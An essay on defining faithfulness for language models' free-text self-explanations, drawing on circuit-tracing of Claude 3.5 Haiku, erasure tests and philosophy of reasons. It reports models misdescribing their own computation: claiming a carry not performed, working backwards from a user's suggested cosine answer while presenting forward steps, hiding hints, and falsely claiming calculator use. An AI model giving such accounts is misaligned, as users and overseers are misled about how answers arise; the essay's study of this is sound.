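# Defining faithfulness for free-text explanations of neural networks

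## Free-text explanations and the computation they describe

A free-text explanation is an account, in ordinary sentences, of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write one when asked how they solved a sum or why they called a film review negative. A free-text explanation that a model gives of its own output is a self-explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definitions, and Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged their field in 2020 to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility.

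### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku during small tasks. For one task, two-digit addition, they gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the computation that led to its answer, 95.

They found that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One route approximates the problem as "something near 36 plus something near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, also identifies a route of intermediate precision.

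Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account for general readers, mentions two less interesting ways the model might have done addition. It might have memorised an enormous table of sums, or it might have used the longhand method that children learn at school. Tracing revealed a small memorised table for single digits inside the last-digit route, but the rest of the computation looked like neither method.

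The researchers then asked the model the same sum, 36+59, in conversation and requested a one-word answer. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1=9). This longhand method is correct, but the tracing had not found it. The researchers also traced the answer given in conversation and found the same input, lookup and sum components, so the model had not switched methods.

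The two accounts differ on the carry. In longhand addition, the ones column has to be added before the tens digit can be determined, because a 1 may need to be carried. In the traced computation, the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum, which is formed in parallel with the work on the last digit, and no step carries a 1 between columns.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and people who explain addition write about carrying. It learned to do arithmetic as a training algorithm adjusted the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nothing forced the model's explanations to match its method. In people the two usually do match, at least roughly, which is why a teacher takes a pupil's good explanation as a sign that the pupil works that way. Queloz and Beckmann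 (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, interpret the case as showing that performing a task and explaining it have become separate abilities.

### Tokens, layers, activations and features

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, and generates one token at a time. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and layers called multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position. Every layer adds its results to the list, where later layers can use them. According to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the list at the first layer encodes little more than which token is present, and a fixed calculation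 converts the list at the last layer into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and position while the network processes an input.

We cannot read a concept such as "the sum ends in 5" directly from a network's activations, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using the same neurons for many concepts. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with the first direction is 1, and its dot product with each of the others is −½, which a threshold can set to zero. The two neurons can therefore represent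 all three concepts without confusion, provided that the concepts rarely occur together.

Researchers call a concept represented in this way a feature. A computation over features is distributed, meaning that many units work in parallel and each carries part of many pieces of information. Queloz and Beckmann compare it to a jury that works in shifts, has no foreman, and must reach a single verdict. Each morning, the members of a new panel choose which of the earlier panels' notes to read and add their own, some expert and some mistaken.

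To find the features behind the sum, the Anthropic researchers trained a second, more legible network to imitate the first one's multi-layer perceptrons. It has 30 million features, of which a couple of hundred are active at a typical token. The researchers labelled features from the inputs that activate them, calculated how strongly each one drives the next, and drew the result as a graph, which they pruned and grouped by hand. The descriptions of the routes above are interpretations of this graph.

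A feature is rarely specific to one task. The feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model must predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to the year before gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two 9s, the model's predicted year changed to 1998.

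Such a replacement is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see what else changes. Interventions are needed because the graph describes the imitation network, and only a test on the original network can show that the original works the same way. In a simple example, the model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

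Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time while the model computed 36+59. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9+9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, and the researchers warn against relying on these numerical patterns. Reversing the features for approximate size changed the estimate of the sum but did not affect the computation of the last digit. Reversing the 6-and-9 lookup features spread the answers over a range of about five numbers.

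These tests are good evidence that the routes exist and are separable, but weaker evidence that no carry exists anywhere in the network, because a step that the imitation missed would not appear in the graph. The imitation is incomplete and reuses the original network's attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

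Other models may also add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found circuits that handle each digit position largely independently. They then altered the units digit so that it should have produced a carry, and checked whether the tens digit changed too. Their results suggest that separate mechanisms handle the carry. The same reply about carrying the 1 might therefore be more accurate for one model than for another.

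### When the text is written and what it can affect

Claude's reply about the sum is a post-hoc explanation, one written after the answer is fixed. The model had already written 95 when it described carrying, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce that answer. The model may still have had access to traces of the real computation, since attention lets later positions use information from earlier ones. But it could write a good paragraph about how to get 95 without using them. Its ability to report the computation was probably also limited. Gurnee and colleagues find that models keep a small set of internal representations available for report, while a much larger volume of processing is beyond what they can put into words.

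With a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, and every token it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. The model can therefore use a written carry in later steps of an addition. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this by having Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, add numbers step by step and blocking its attention to chosen lines of its working as it continued writing. Blocking only the line that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random line, possibly because the line before it usually stated the carry too. Blocking both lines made the fully trained version of the model get the relevant digit wrong more often than blocking random pairs of lines did. It also caused errors in other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry cannot account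 for all of the damage.

Dalton also looked for the carry inside the network. Simple classifiers could detect it in the activations with good accuracy. He then tried to change it by taking pairs of sums that differed in whether a 1 came into a given column and copying activations from one sum into the other. In 64 such pairs, this never produced the complete answer that the changed carry should have given, and two other techniques also failed to control the carry reliably. Finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it, at least not in the form or place where the researcher found it.

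A separate network can also produce text about a model's computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one network to turn an activation into prose and another to rebuild the activation from that prose alone. Both networks start as copies of the model under study, and the training rewards accurate rebuilding. The prose describes a single activation, at one layer and position, and doesn't affect the model's answer unless researchers convert it back into an activation and insert that into the model. The prose also contains some plainly false details about the input.

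### What a definition of faithfulness has to specify

One older style of explanation highlights the input words that mattered most. A researcher can check it by deleting those words and running the model again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that free-text explanations can't be checked this way. For example, a model might explain its answer to "36+59" by saying it "carried the 1", but a researcher can't delete those words from the prompt because they aren't in it.

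A free-text explanation is a sequence of claims, but it describes numerical operations that run in parallel. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as a lasting cause of unfaithfulness, because a single narrative can follow at most one of many simultaneous pathways. A further problem is whether such a computation contains anything that should be called "the reason". Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires deciding which of its claims to test, what to test them against, and how close a match to require.

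Claude's reply contains four claims, and whether it counts as faithful depends heavily on each decision. The claim that the result was 95 is true but doesn't describe the method. The claim that the model added 6 and 9 partly matches the lookup feature, which produces a final 5 rather than the 15 in the reply. Nothing in the graph corresponds to the carry or the sum 3+5+1. The reply therefore fails under a definition that requires every claim to match the computation, but gets partial credit under one that scores each claim separately.

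The reply's claims can be compared with the graph or with the model's behaviour. The reply does better against behaviour, because a reader who believed it would expect correct answers to sums like this one, and the longhand method and the model's own give the same answer whenever both succeed. But the two methods fail differently. Someone who forgets the carry in 36+59 gets 85, while disabling the lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku spread its answers over neighbouring numbers. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise earlier frameworks for under-specifying operational details of this kind.

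It is harder to settle how closely an explanation must match the computation. Hundreds of features were active during the sum, too many for a useful sentence to list. "I estimated about 92 and worked out that the last digit was 5" leaves out nearly everything, but most people would still consider it faithful. Barez and colleagues accept such omissions as long as the text gives the causally important operations. They classify the 36+59 reply as incomplete, "lossy, not false", because it leaves out the lookup. That seems too lenient, because the reply also reports a carry that the tracing did not find. A definition of faithfulness needs to specify whether an invented step is worse than a missing one.

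## Faithfulness and plausibility

Claude's reply about carrying the 1 would convince most readers, although the tracing showed no carry. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often failed to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Many papers measured one without naming it, and some treated the two as the same.

To show the danger, they describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge believes the explanation describes how the program made its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it and may rely on grounds the program never used.

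### Why human judgement cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings of explanation quality as a test of faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't know how the model reached its answer. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) followed the same rule. Its three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations, but did not judge whether the explanations matched the model's use of its input.

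People can still help assess whether an explanation is faithful if they have separate evidence about the model's computation. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude computed 36+59 had such evidence, so they could compare Claude's reply with it instead of relying on how good the reply sounded.

Another common method compares the model's explanation with a "gold" explanation that a person wrote or highlighted for the same question. This fails for a similar reason. A gold explanation gives a person's reasons for the correct answer, so it can't describe how a model reached a wrong answer, or how it reached the right one by an unusual method. A gold explanation for 36+59=95 would probably describe carrying the 1, so Claude's reply would get nearly full marks.

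Researchers also measure whether explanations help people with a task, such as answering trivia questions with a model's assistance. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show that an explanation can help without being faithful. The system produces a heat-map, which is supposed to highlight the input words that mattered most to the model. Instead, it highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they tend to accept the correct answers and question the wrong ones.

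Suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user who accepts every answer scores 70, while one who reverses the answer whenever the system highlights punctuation scores 100. The heat-maps show whether the answer is right, but not which words the model relied on, because the system picked them at random. The link would be weaker in a real system, but any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results.

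### Examples of the four combinations

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that language models write plausible explanations by default. Developers train the models on human writing and then on people's ratings of their responses. A rater can tell whether an explanation is coherent, but usually not whether it matches the model's computation, so training on ratings rewards plausibility. Agarwal and colleagues suspect it may even make explanations less faithful.

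They illustrate the risk with a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. The model generates an explanation that cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, and a physician accepts it because it sounds medically sensible. But the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the day of the week of the appointment, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that mentioned the day of the week would have been faithful but implausible, and the physician would have had good reason to ignore the prediction.

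Agarwal and colleagues illustrate a faithful but implausible explanation with a student who asks a model what 5! is. A faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, which doesn't help the student, whereas 5×4×3×2×1=120 does. But most people would believe that a model had memorised 5!, so the explanation is unhelpful rather than implausible. The example is therefore about usefulness, which is different from both faithfulness and plausibility.

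An explanation can also have both properties or neither. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would be a plausible explanation of Claude's answer "Austin". It would be largely faithful too, because intervening on the Texas features changed the answer. The heat map that highlights random punctuation is neither faithful nor plausible.

### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

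If human judgement is ruled out, researchers have to test an explanation against the model's behaviour or its internal workings. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests researchers were using in 2020. They wanted to make these assumptions explicit, and did not necessarily endorse them.

The model assumption is that two models reason in the same way exactly when they make the same predictions. Under this assumption, if an explanation method gives different explanations for two models that always agree, it must be unfaithful to at least one of them. The assumption also allows a direct test when the explanation can itself make decisions, as a short list of rules can. The tester runs the rules on many inputs and counts how often they agree with the model. If the explanation is in prose, people can instead try to predict the model's output from it.

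The prediction assumption applies to a single model and states that it makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same output. One such pair is enough to refute faithfulness, but proving it might require checking every possible input.

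The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Under this assumption, testers can check a heat-map by erasing words. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads text x, and let r be the words the heat-map highlights. Comprehensiveness is p(x) − p(x without r), which should be high if the model relied on those words. Sufficiency is p(x) − p(r alone), which should be close to zero if those words were enough. For example, if the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the highlighted words and 0.85 for those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05.

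### Whether the assumptions hold for language models

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that all three assumptions fail for language models. Their opinion paper reports no new experiments, and its three objections differ in strength.

They object to the model assumption because a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice. A single run therefore can't establish whether two models agree, though repeating each run can reduce this problem. The addition example raises a more basic difficulty. Different methods can produce the same sums, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that they reason alike, even if neither varies between runs.

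One objection to the prediction assumption is that language models are sensitive to details that people barely notice. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and so can asking it to explain itself. Two prompts that look the same to a person may therefore not be similar inputs for the model. If a small rewording changes the explanation, the tester can't easily tell whether the explanation is unreliable or the model reasoned differently.

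They argue that the linearity assumption fails because a model may ignore its input and answer from knowledge stored during training. For example, it may still call a review positive after a researcher has removed every word that expresses an opinion. Erasing words also produces unnatural text, which can cause other changes, such as a refusal to answer. And words often don't contribute independently. For example, the effect of "good" in "not good" depends on "not".

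In one of the studies they cite, *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran an erasure test, masking words that a model had named as important and counting how often its answer changed. On two of their three tasks, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B changed fewer than 2% of their answers even when the entire input was masked. The researchers attribute this not to stored knowledge but to the models being close to guessing on these tasks and tending to give the same label regardless of the text. After further training on one of the tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, masking everything changed 69% of Mistral's answers and 57% of Llama-2's. Erasure is therefore more informative for a model that can do the task.

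Even where the linearity assumption fails, erasure can provide evidence against an explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a sign of unfaithfulness if masking the words an explanation identifies as important changes nothing. Their objections mainly weaken the inference that an explanation is faithful because it passes a test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that different tests depend on different assumptions, so their results can vary between tasks and models.

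### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to construct cases in which an explanation method failed, and then concluded that the method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because every method will fail on some inputs, and they doubt that a strictly faithful explanation exists. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will sometimes differ from what the model did.

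This argument is convincing about omissions, but it doesn't show that an explanation has to include anything false. A single score can fail to distinguish leaving a step out from inventing one. An explanation that scores 0.8 might describe four-fifths of the steps accurately and omit the rest, or it might seem complete but have one-fifth of its steps invented.

Jacovi and Goldberg want a definition that lets researchers say when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They suggest measuring a method's degree of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, since it might be faithful for film reviews but not for answering questions. Researchers could also measure it for particular regions of the input, such as a group of similar inputs or a single one. A physician with one patient needs to know whether the explanation for that patient is faithful, and an average over thousands of patients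 is a poor substitute. The method in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) estimates faithfulness for both individual questions and whole datasets.

Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact formula to others, and the choice of baseline matters. After Fayyaz and colleagues trained Mistral on each task, masking the words that the model named changed 16% of its answers about sentence pairs and 9% of its answers about people's medical occupations. Masking everything changed 69% and 85%, so by that standard the explanations were more faithful for the sentence pairs. But masking random words changed 27% and 3%, which means Mistral's choices were better than random only for the occupations. Part of the shortfall on sentence pairs may be technical, because models sometimes named too few words or words that weren't in the text.

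### What readers think an explanation means

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that even a faithful explanation can mislead. They studied models in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers generally called the highlights faithful because the predictor provably had no other input.

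However, the selector can pass information to the predictor in ways that a reader wouldn't expect. For example, it could highlight words near the beginning of a review to signal "positive" and words near the end to signal "negative". The predictor could then ignore what the words mean. To test for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the positions of the highlights alone. This classifier correctly predicted one system's decisions on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The system's design allowed the predictor to use the positions, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

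The selector can also make the decision itself and produce a highlight that omits the reason for it. In another of their invented examples, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses "negative" and passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight accurately shows the predictor's input. But a reader would conclude that the model had reacted to the reviewer's disappointment, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision.

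Jacovi and Goldberg explain these failures with a distinction from social science. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that produced a decision, while social attribution identifies the intention that an observer reads into it. People read intentions even into simple shapes moving around a screen. Readers of a highlight may assume that the model first summarised the text and then judged the summary, or that it decided first and then looked for evidence. An explanation is "aligned" if the model behaves as readers assume.

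They propose a different design. The predictor first decides from the full text, and the selector then has to find words that, on their own, lead the predictor to the same decision. These highlights support the narrower claim that the words are evidence for the decision, but the design guarantees that this claim is true.

The problem is probably worse for free-text explanations, because sentences such as "I added the ones and carried the 1" already describe what a person would do. Even if a network has some mechanism for carries, a reader will imagine a series of deliberate steps. Making the text more plausible would not help. Jacovi and Goldberg regard plausibility as a goal that an explainer may have, but one that can conflict with the reader's goal of understanding the decision rather than being persuaded of it. They consider pursuing plausibility an ethical issue because, when the decision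 is wrong, persuasion makes an innocent mistake resemble a lie.

### Studies that measured both properties

The few studies that measured both faithfulness and plausibility mostly suggest that more plausible explanations tend to be more faithful, contrary to what researchers have often assumed. However, their samples are small, and some of their measures mix the two properties.

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) found that faithfulness and plausibility scores correlated positively on both tasks where they compared them, although they urge caution because of the sample size. They tested six versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, with 100 examples for each task. To measure faithfulness, they changed a few words of the input so that the answer should change, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought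 back the original output. They did this for both the answer and the explanation, and scored faithfulness by how similar the two resulting maps were. They used GPT-4o to rate plausibility.

The ratings are also a problem because GPT-4o saw gold explanations, and one of its six questions was about faithfulness: whether the explanation accurately described how the model worked. The similarity score doesn't check what the explanation says. A model could rely on "Iran" both when it answers and when it writes an explanation about disappointment.

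In the same study, models trained to follow instructions scored higher on faithfulness than their basic versions in all nine comparisons of size and task. This counts against Agarwal and colleagues' suspicion that training on human ratings makes explanations less faithful. But training wasn't the only difference, because the basic versions received three worked examples in their prompts and the others received none.

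*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scored six small models on two sets of medical questions. Its plausibility score combines similarity to an expert's explanation with consistency across repeated and reworded prompts. On questions about pain treatment, Gemma had the highest plausibility score, 0.79, but a faithfulness score of only 0.23. On questions about research papers, it scored 0.74 for plausibility and 0.65 for faithfulness. The correlation between the two scores across the six models, calculated from the published scores, is 0.37 for the pain questions and 0.79 for the research-paper questions. With only six models, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. One part of the faithfulness score rewards a model for changing its answer when given an explanation rewritten to support the opposite answer, which may only show that the model is easily swayed.

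*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) compared six methods of ranking input words by their importance to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-4 also ranked the words, as a substitute for a human expert, on between 78 and 194 texts for each model and dataset. Most of the methods' rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. The two best methods shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on two datasets, which Lu and Ma count as significant overlap. But these texts average only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words from the same text would overlap by about half.

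They also found that GPT-4's rankings did well on the tests of faithfulness. On news articles classified by BERT, the words GPT-4 chose had a comprehensiveness of 0.58, compared with 0.89 for the best method and between 0.13 and 0.44 for the four weakest. GPT-4 had access only to the text and the label, not to BERT's workings. Similarly, Fayyaz and colleagues found that after further training, masking the words that people had highlighted changed more answers than masking the words that the model named, for all nine combinations of model and task.

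Sensible guesses about which words mattered were often right because the models had learned their tasks reasonably well and often relied on the words that should matter. The researchers knew this only because they had erased the words and checked, so these results don't mean that people can judge faithfulness. The same guess would fail for the epilepsy model that relied on the day of the week, and physicians most need a faithful explanation in cases like that.

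Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 patients' questions. The lay people rated all three models favourably and similarly, while the physicians clearly distinguished between them. The physicians judged qualities such as medical accuracy and logical consistency, which belong to plausibility or to the quality of the advice, although Afolabi and colleagues describe these ratings as assessments of faithfulness. In a separate test on 100 exam questions, the researchers added hints that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Because the ratings and the hints involved different questions, the study can't show whether the more plausible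 explanations were also more faithful.

Plausibility and faithfulness would remain separate concepts even if they correlated strongly across models. Such a correlation would mean that models with more plausible explanations tend to have more faithful ones, perhaps because those models are better at the task, but it wouldn't show whether a particular explanation is faithful. Shailya and colleagues nevertheless combine the two properties into one trust score, their harmonic mean. An explanation with a plausibility of 0.8 and a faithfulness of 0.2 scores 0.32, and so does one with these values reversed, although the first is far more dangerous for the judge deciding about a defendant.

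## Justifying an answer and explaining what caused it

An unfaithful explanation can still give good reasons for an answer. The longhand method in Claude's reply proves that 36+59=95, whether or not Claude used it. The reply's reasons support the answer, which makes it a sound justification, but it is a poor causal explanation because it misdescribes how Claude got the answer. The word "because" can introduce either one, so readers can easily confuse them.

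### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers have studied this ambiguity mostly in human action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that the person thought counted in favour of the action and acted on. An explanatory reason helps explain the action, even if it doesn't justify the action and the person didn't have it in mind.

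Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But perhaps some ministers backed it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax, though it was at most part of the government's reason.

Shakespeare's Othello shows how a motivating reason can differ from an explanatory one. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into believing that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so he has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which can't explain the killing because it never happened. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believed she was unfaithful.

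Applied to a model, the three kinds are a consideration that supports the answer, a consideration that the model took to support it, and a cause of the answer. The second is the hardest to apply, because philosophers disagree about whether language models take anything to support an answer. A modest version requires only that the network represents the consideration and uses it to reach the answer, as Claude used a representation of Texas to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". A stray comma that changes a model's answer is a cause of that answer, but it isn't a consideration even in this modest sense.

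### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

In the 1950s, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that people's reasons cause their actions. In their view, a reason explains an action by showing why it seemed worth doing to the person, and causes are irrelevant to that kind of understanding. Donald Davidson replied in his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*.

Davidson analyses a reason for acting as a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, paired with a belief that the action will satisfy it. A man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise will help, and exercise, yet go to the gym only to see his friends. He has a reason to exercise, but it is not why he exercises. Davidson concluded that an account of reasons must distinguish acting for a reason from merely having that reason when one acts. He proposed that when someone acts for a reason,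 the attitude and belief cause the action. His main argument was that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative.

One objection was that causes require laws, and no law connects reasons with actions. People who receive the same threat, for example, don't all respond alike. Davidson answered that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may be stated in very different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, no law of nature connects page 5 events with page 13 events. The laws that cover human actions might be neurological or physical.

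A free-text explanation can therefore make a true causal claim about a numerical process in everyday words. Claude's reply about the sum is unfaithful because it describes a carry that the model didn't perform, not because it doesn't mention activations.

Davidson did not think causation was sufficient. In a later essay he imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason. Similarly, an experiment may show that a phrase in the prompt affected a model's answer without showing that it did so in the way the explanation describes.

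### A suggested answer to a trigonometry problem

The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition also asked it to find cos(23423) and multiply by 5, which it could not do directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote its steps in the normal order, giving a cosine that began 0.8, multiplying it by 5 and arriving at 4.

The tracing showed that Claude had worked backwards from the user's suggested answer, 4. Features for the 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated a feature that the researchers labelled "4/5 → 0.8", which produced the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the value Claude wrote away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude consistently produced a chain of thought that ended at the new one.

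For comparison, they gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the tracing showed it computing the square root of 64. Changing the suggested answer did not change the result, although it led to some second-guessing.

Claude's text about the cosine contains claims of different kinds:

- "The cosine is about 0.8" is a claim about mathematics. It is offered as a premise that supports 4, but it is false. The cosine of 23423 is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.
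- "Multiplying by 5 gives 4" is correct arithmetic, and a legitimate step in a justification. It may also describe a real cause, because Claude had already written the 0.8 and could use it in the next step.
- The order of the steps implies that Claude found the cosine independently and that this led it to 4. This is a false causal claim, because the 4 came first.

Claude also left out the user's suggestion, which was the most important cause of its answer. The suggestion did provide some justification, since a person who has worked a problem out by hand is more likely to be right than someone guessing. "I can't calculate this cosine, so I'm relying on your answer" would have been faithful and would have shown the user how weak the support was.

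Barez and colleagues retell the case as if Claude had written "4/5 → 0.8" in its derivation. In the original study, this was the name of an internal feature. The difference matters because Claude would have disclosed the backward step if it had written that it divided the user's answer by 5.

When the prompt contained no suggested answer, Claude said it had used a calculator. It had no access to one, so this was an explicit false claim about what caused its answer. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that Claude was probably guessing, though their method could have missed one. They couldn't determine why Claude attended to the user's suggestion in the version that included one. Their evidence that the suggestion produced the 0.8 is strong, but it comes from one artificial problem, and they already had a good idea of what they would find.

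### Why models learn to justify

Most explanations that people write are justifications. A student shows her working to prove that the answer is right, and a critic lists the faults that warrant a bad review. Neither is trying to report what happened in their brain. A model trained on such writing learns what a good argument for an answer looks like.

In 2019, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues collected explanations for common-sense questions to use as training data. They showed people each question with the correct answer marked and asked why it was the most appropriate one. These people hadn't chosen the answer themselves, so they could only justify it.

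Let x be a question, y its answer and e an explanation written by a person. Training a model on this example reduces the loss −log p(e | x, y), which raises the probability the model gives to the person's words. The loss has no term for how the model itself computes y. If one model adds by carrying and another by estimating, and both are trained on the same explanation about carrying, both do equally well by reproducing it, even though it is roughly faithful only for the first model.

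So training of this kind produces faithful explanations only when the model happens to work the way people say they themselves work. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore treat self-explanations as products of a model's ability to generate justifications, and recommend judging them as arguments.

### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that self-explanations are not really explanations. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts one token after another, as it did to produce the output. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the output. If the model can't access these while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them.

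Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't solve the problem. The request may change the answer, and perhaps improve it, but E is still output of the same kind as the answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

He illustrates the danger with two New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. This reply was no more reliable than the original output. It was about the cases rather than ChatGPT's own workings, so the example shows misplaced trust more than a false self-explanation.

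Sarkar hesitates even to call these texts justifications, because the word suggests that the model has reflected on its answer. He prefers to describe them as samples of text "with the shape of justifications". This seems too strict, because whether reasons support an answer doesn't depend on how they were produced. The longhand addition, for example, would prove that 36+59=95 even if it had been typed at random.

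The rest of the argument depends on whether that condition holds. E could still be accurate even though it comes from a new run of the model. A witness's testimony also comes from a new process, long after the event, but it can be accurate because memory carries information from the event to the courtroom. Attention could similarly carry information about how the model computed O into the new run. Sarkar shows that the model is not guaranteed to use this information, but does not show that it cannot. Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat his argument and conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely. Experiments on whether models can predict their own behaviour provide more direct evidence.

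### Explanations built apart from a program's reasoning

An earlier generation of researchers deliberately separated explanation from reasoning in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems. Mycin, a 1970s medical program that recommended antibiotics, was one of the first that could explain its reasoning. Users could ask it "why" and "how", and it displayed the rules it had followed.

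A record of this kind, called a trace, is almost by definition a faithful causal explanation. It can be a poor justification, though. Mycin had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The doctors who devised the rule knew that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason. A trace could therefore show that the program had rejected the drug because of the patient's age, but a parent reading it wouldn't learn why age mattered.

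In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that traces suited engineers maintaining a system much better than the people using it. They held that an effective explanation often had to reorganise the program's reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem that required knowledge of the subject as well as the program's actual reasoning.

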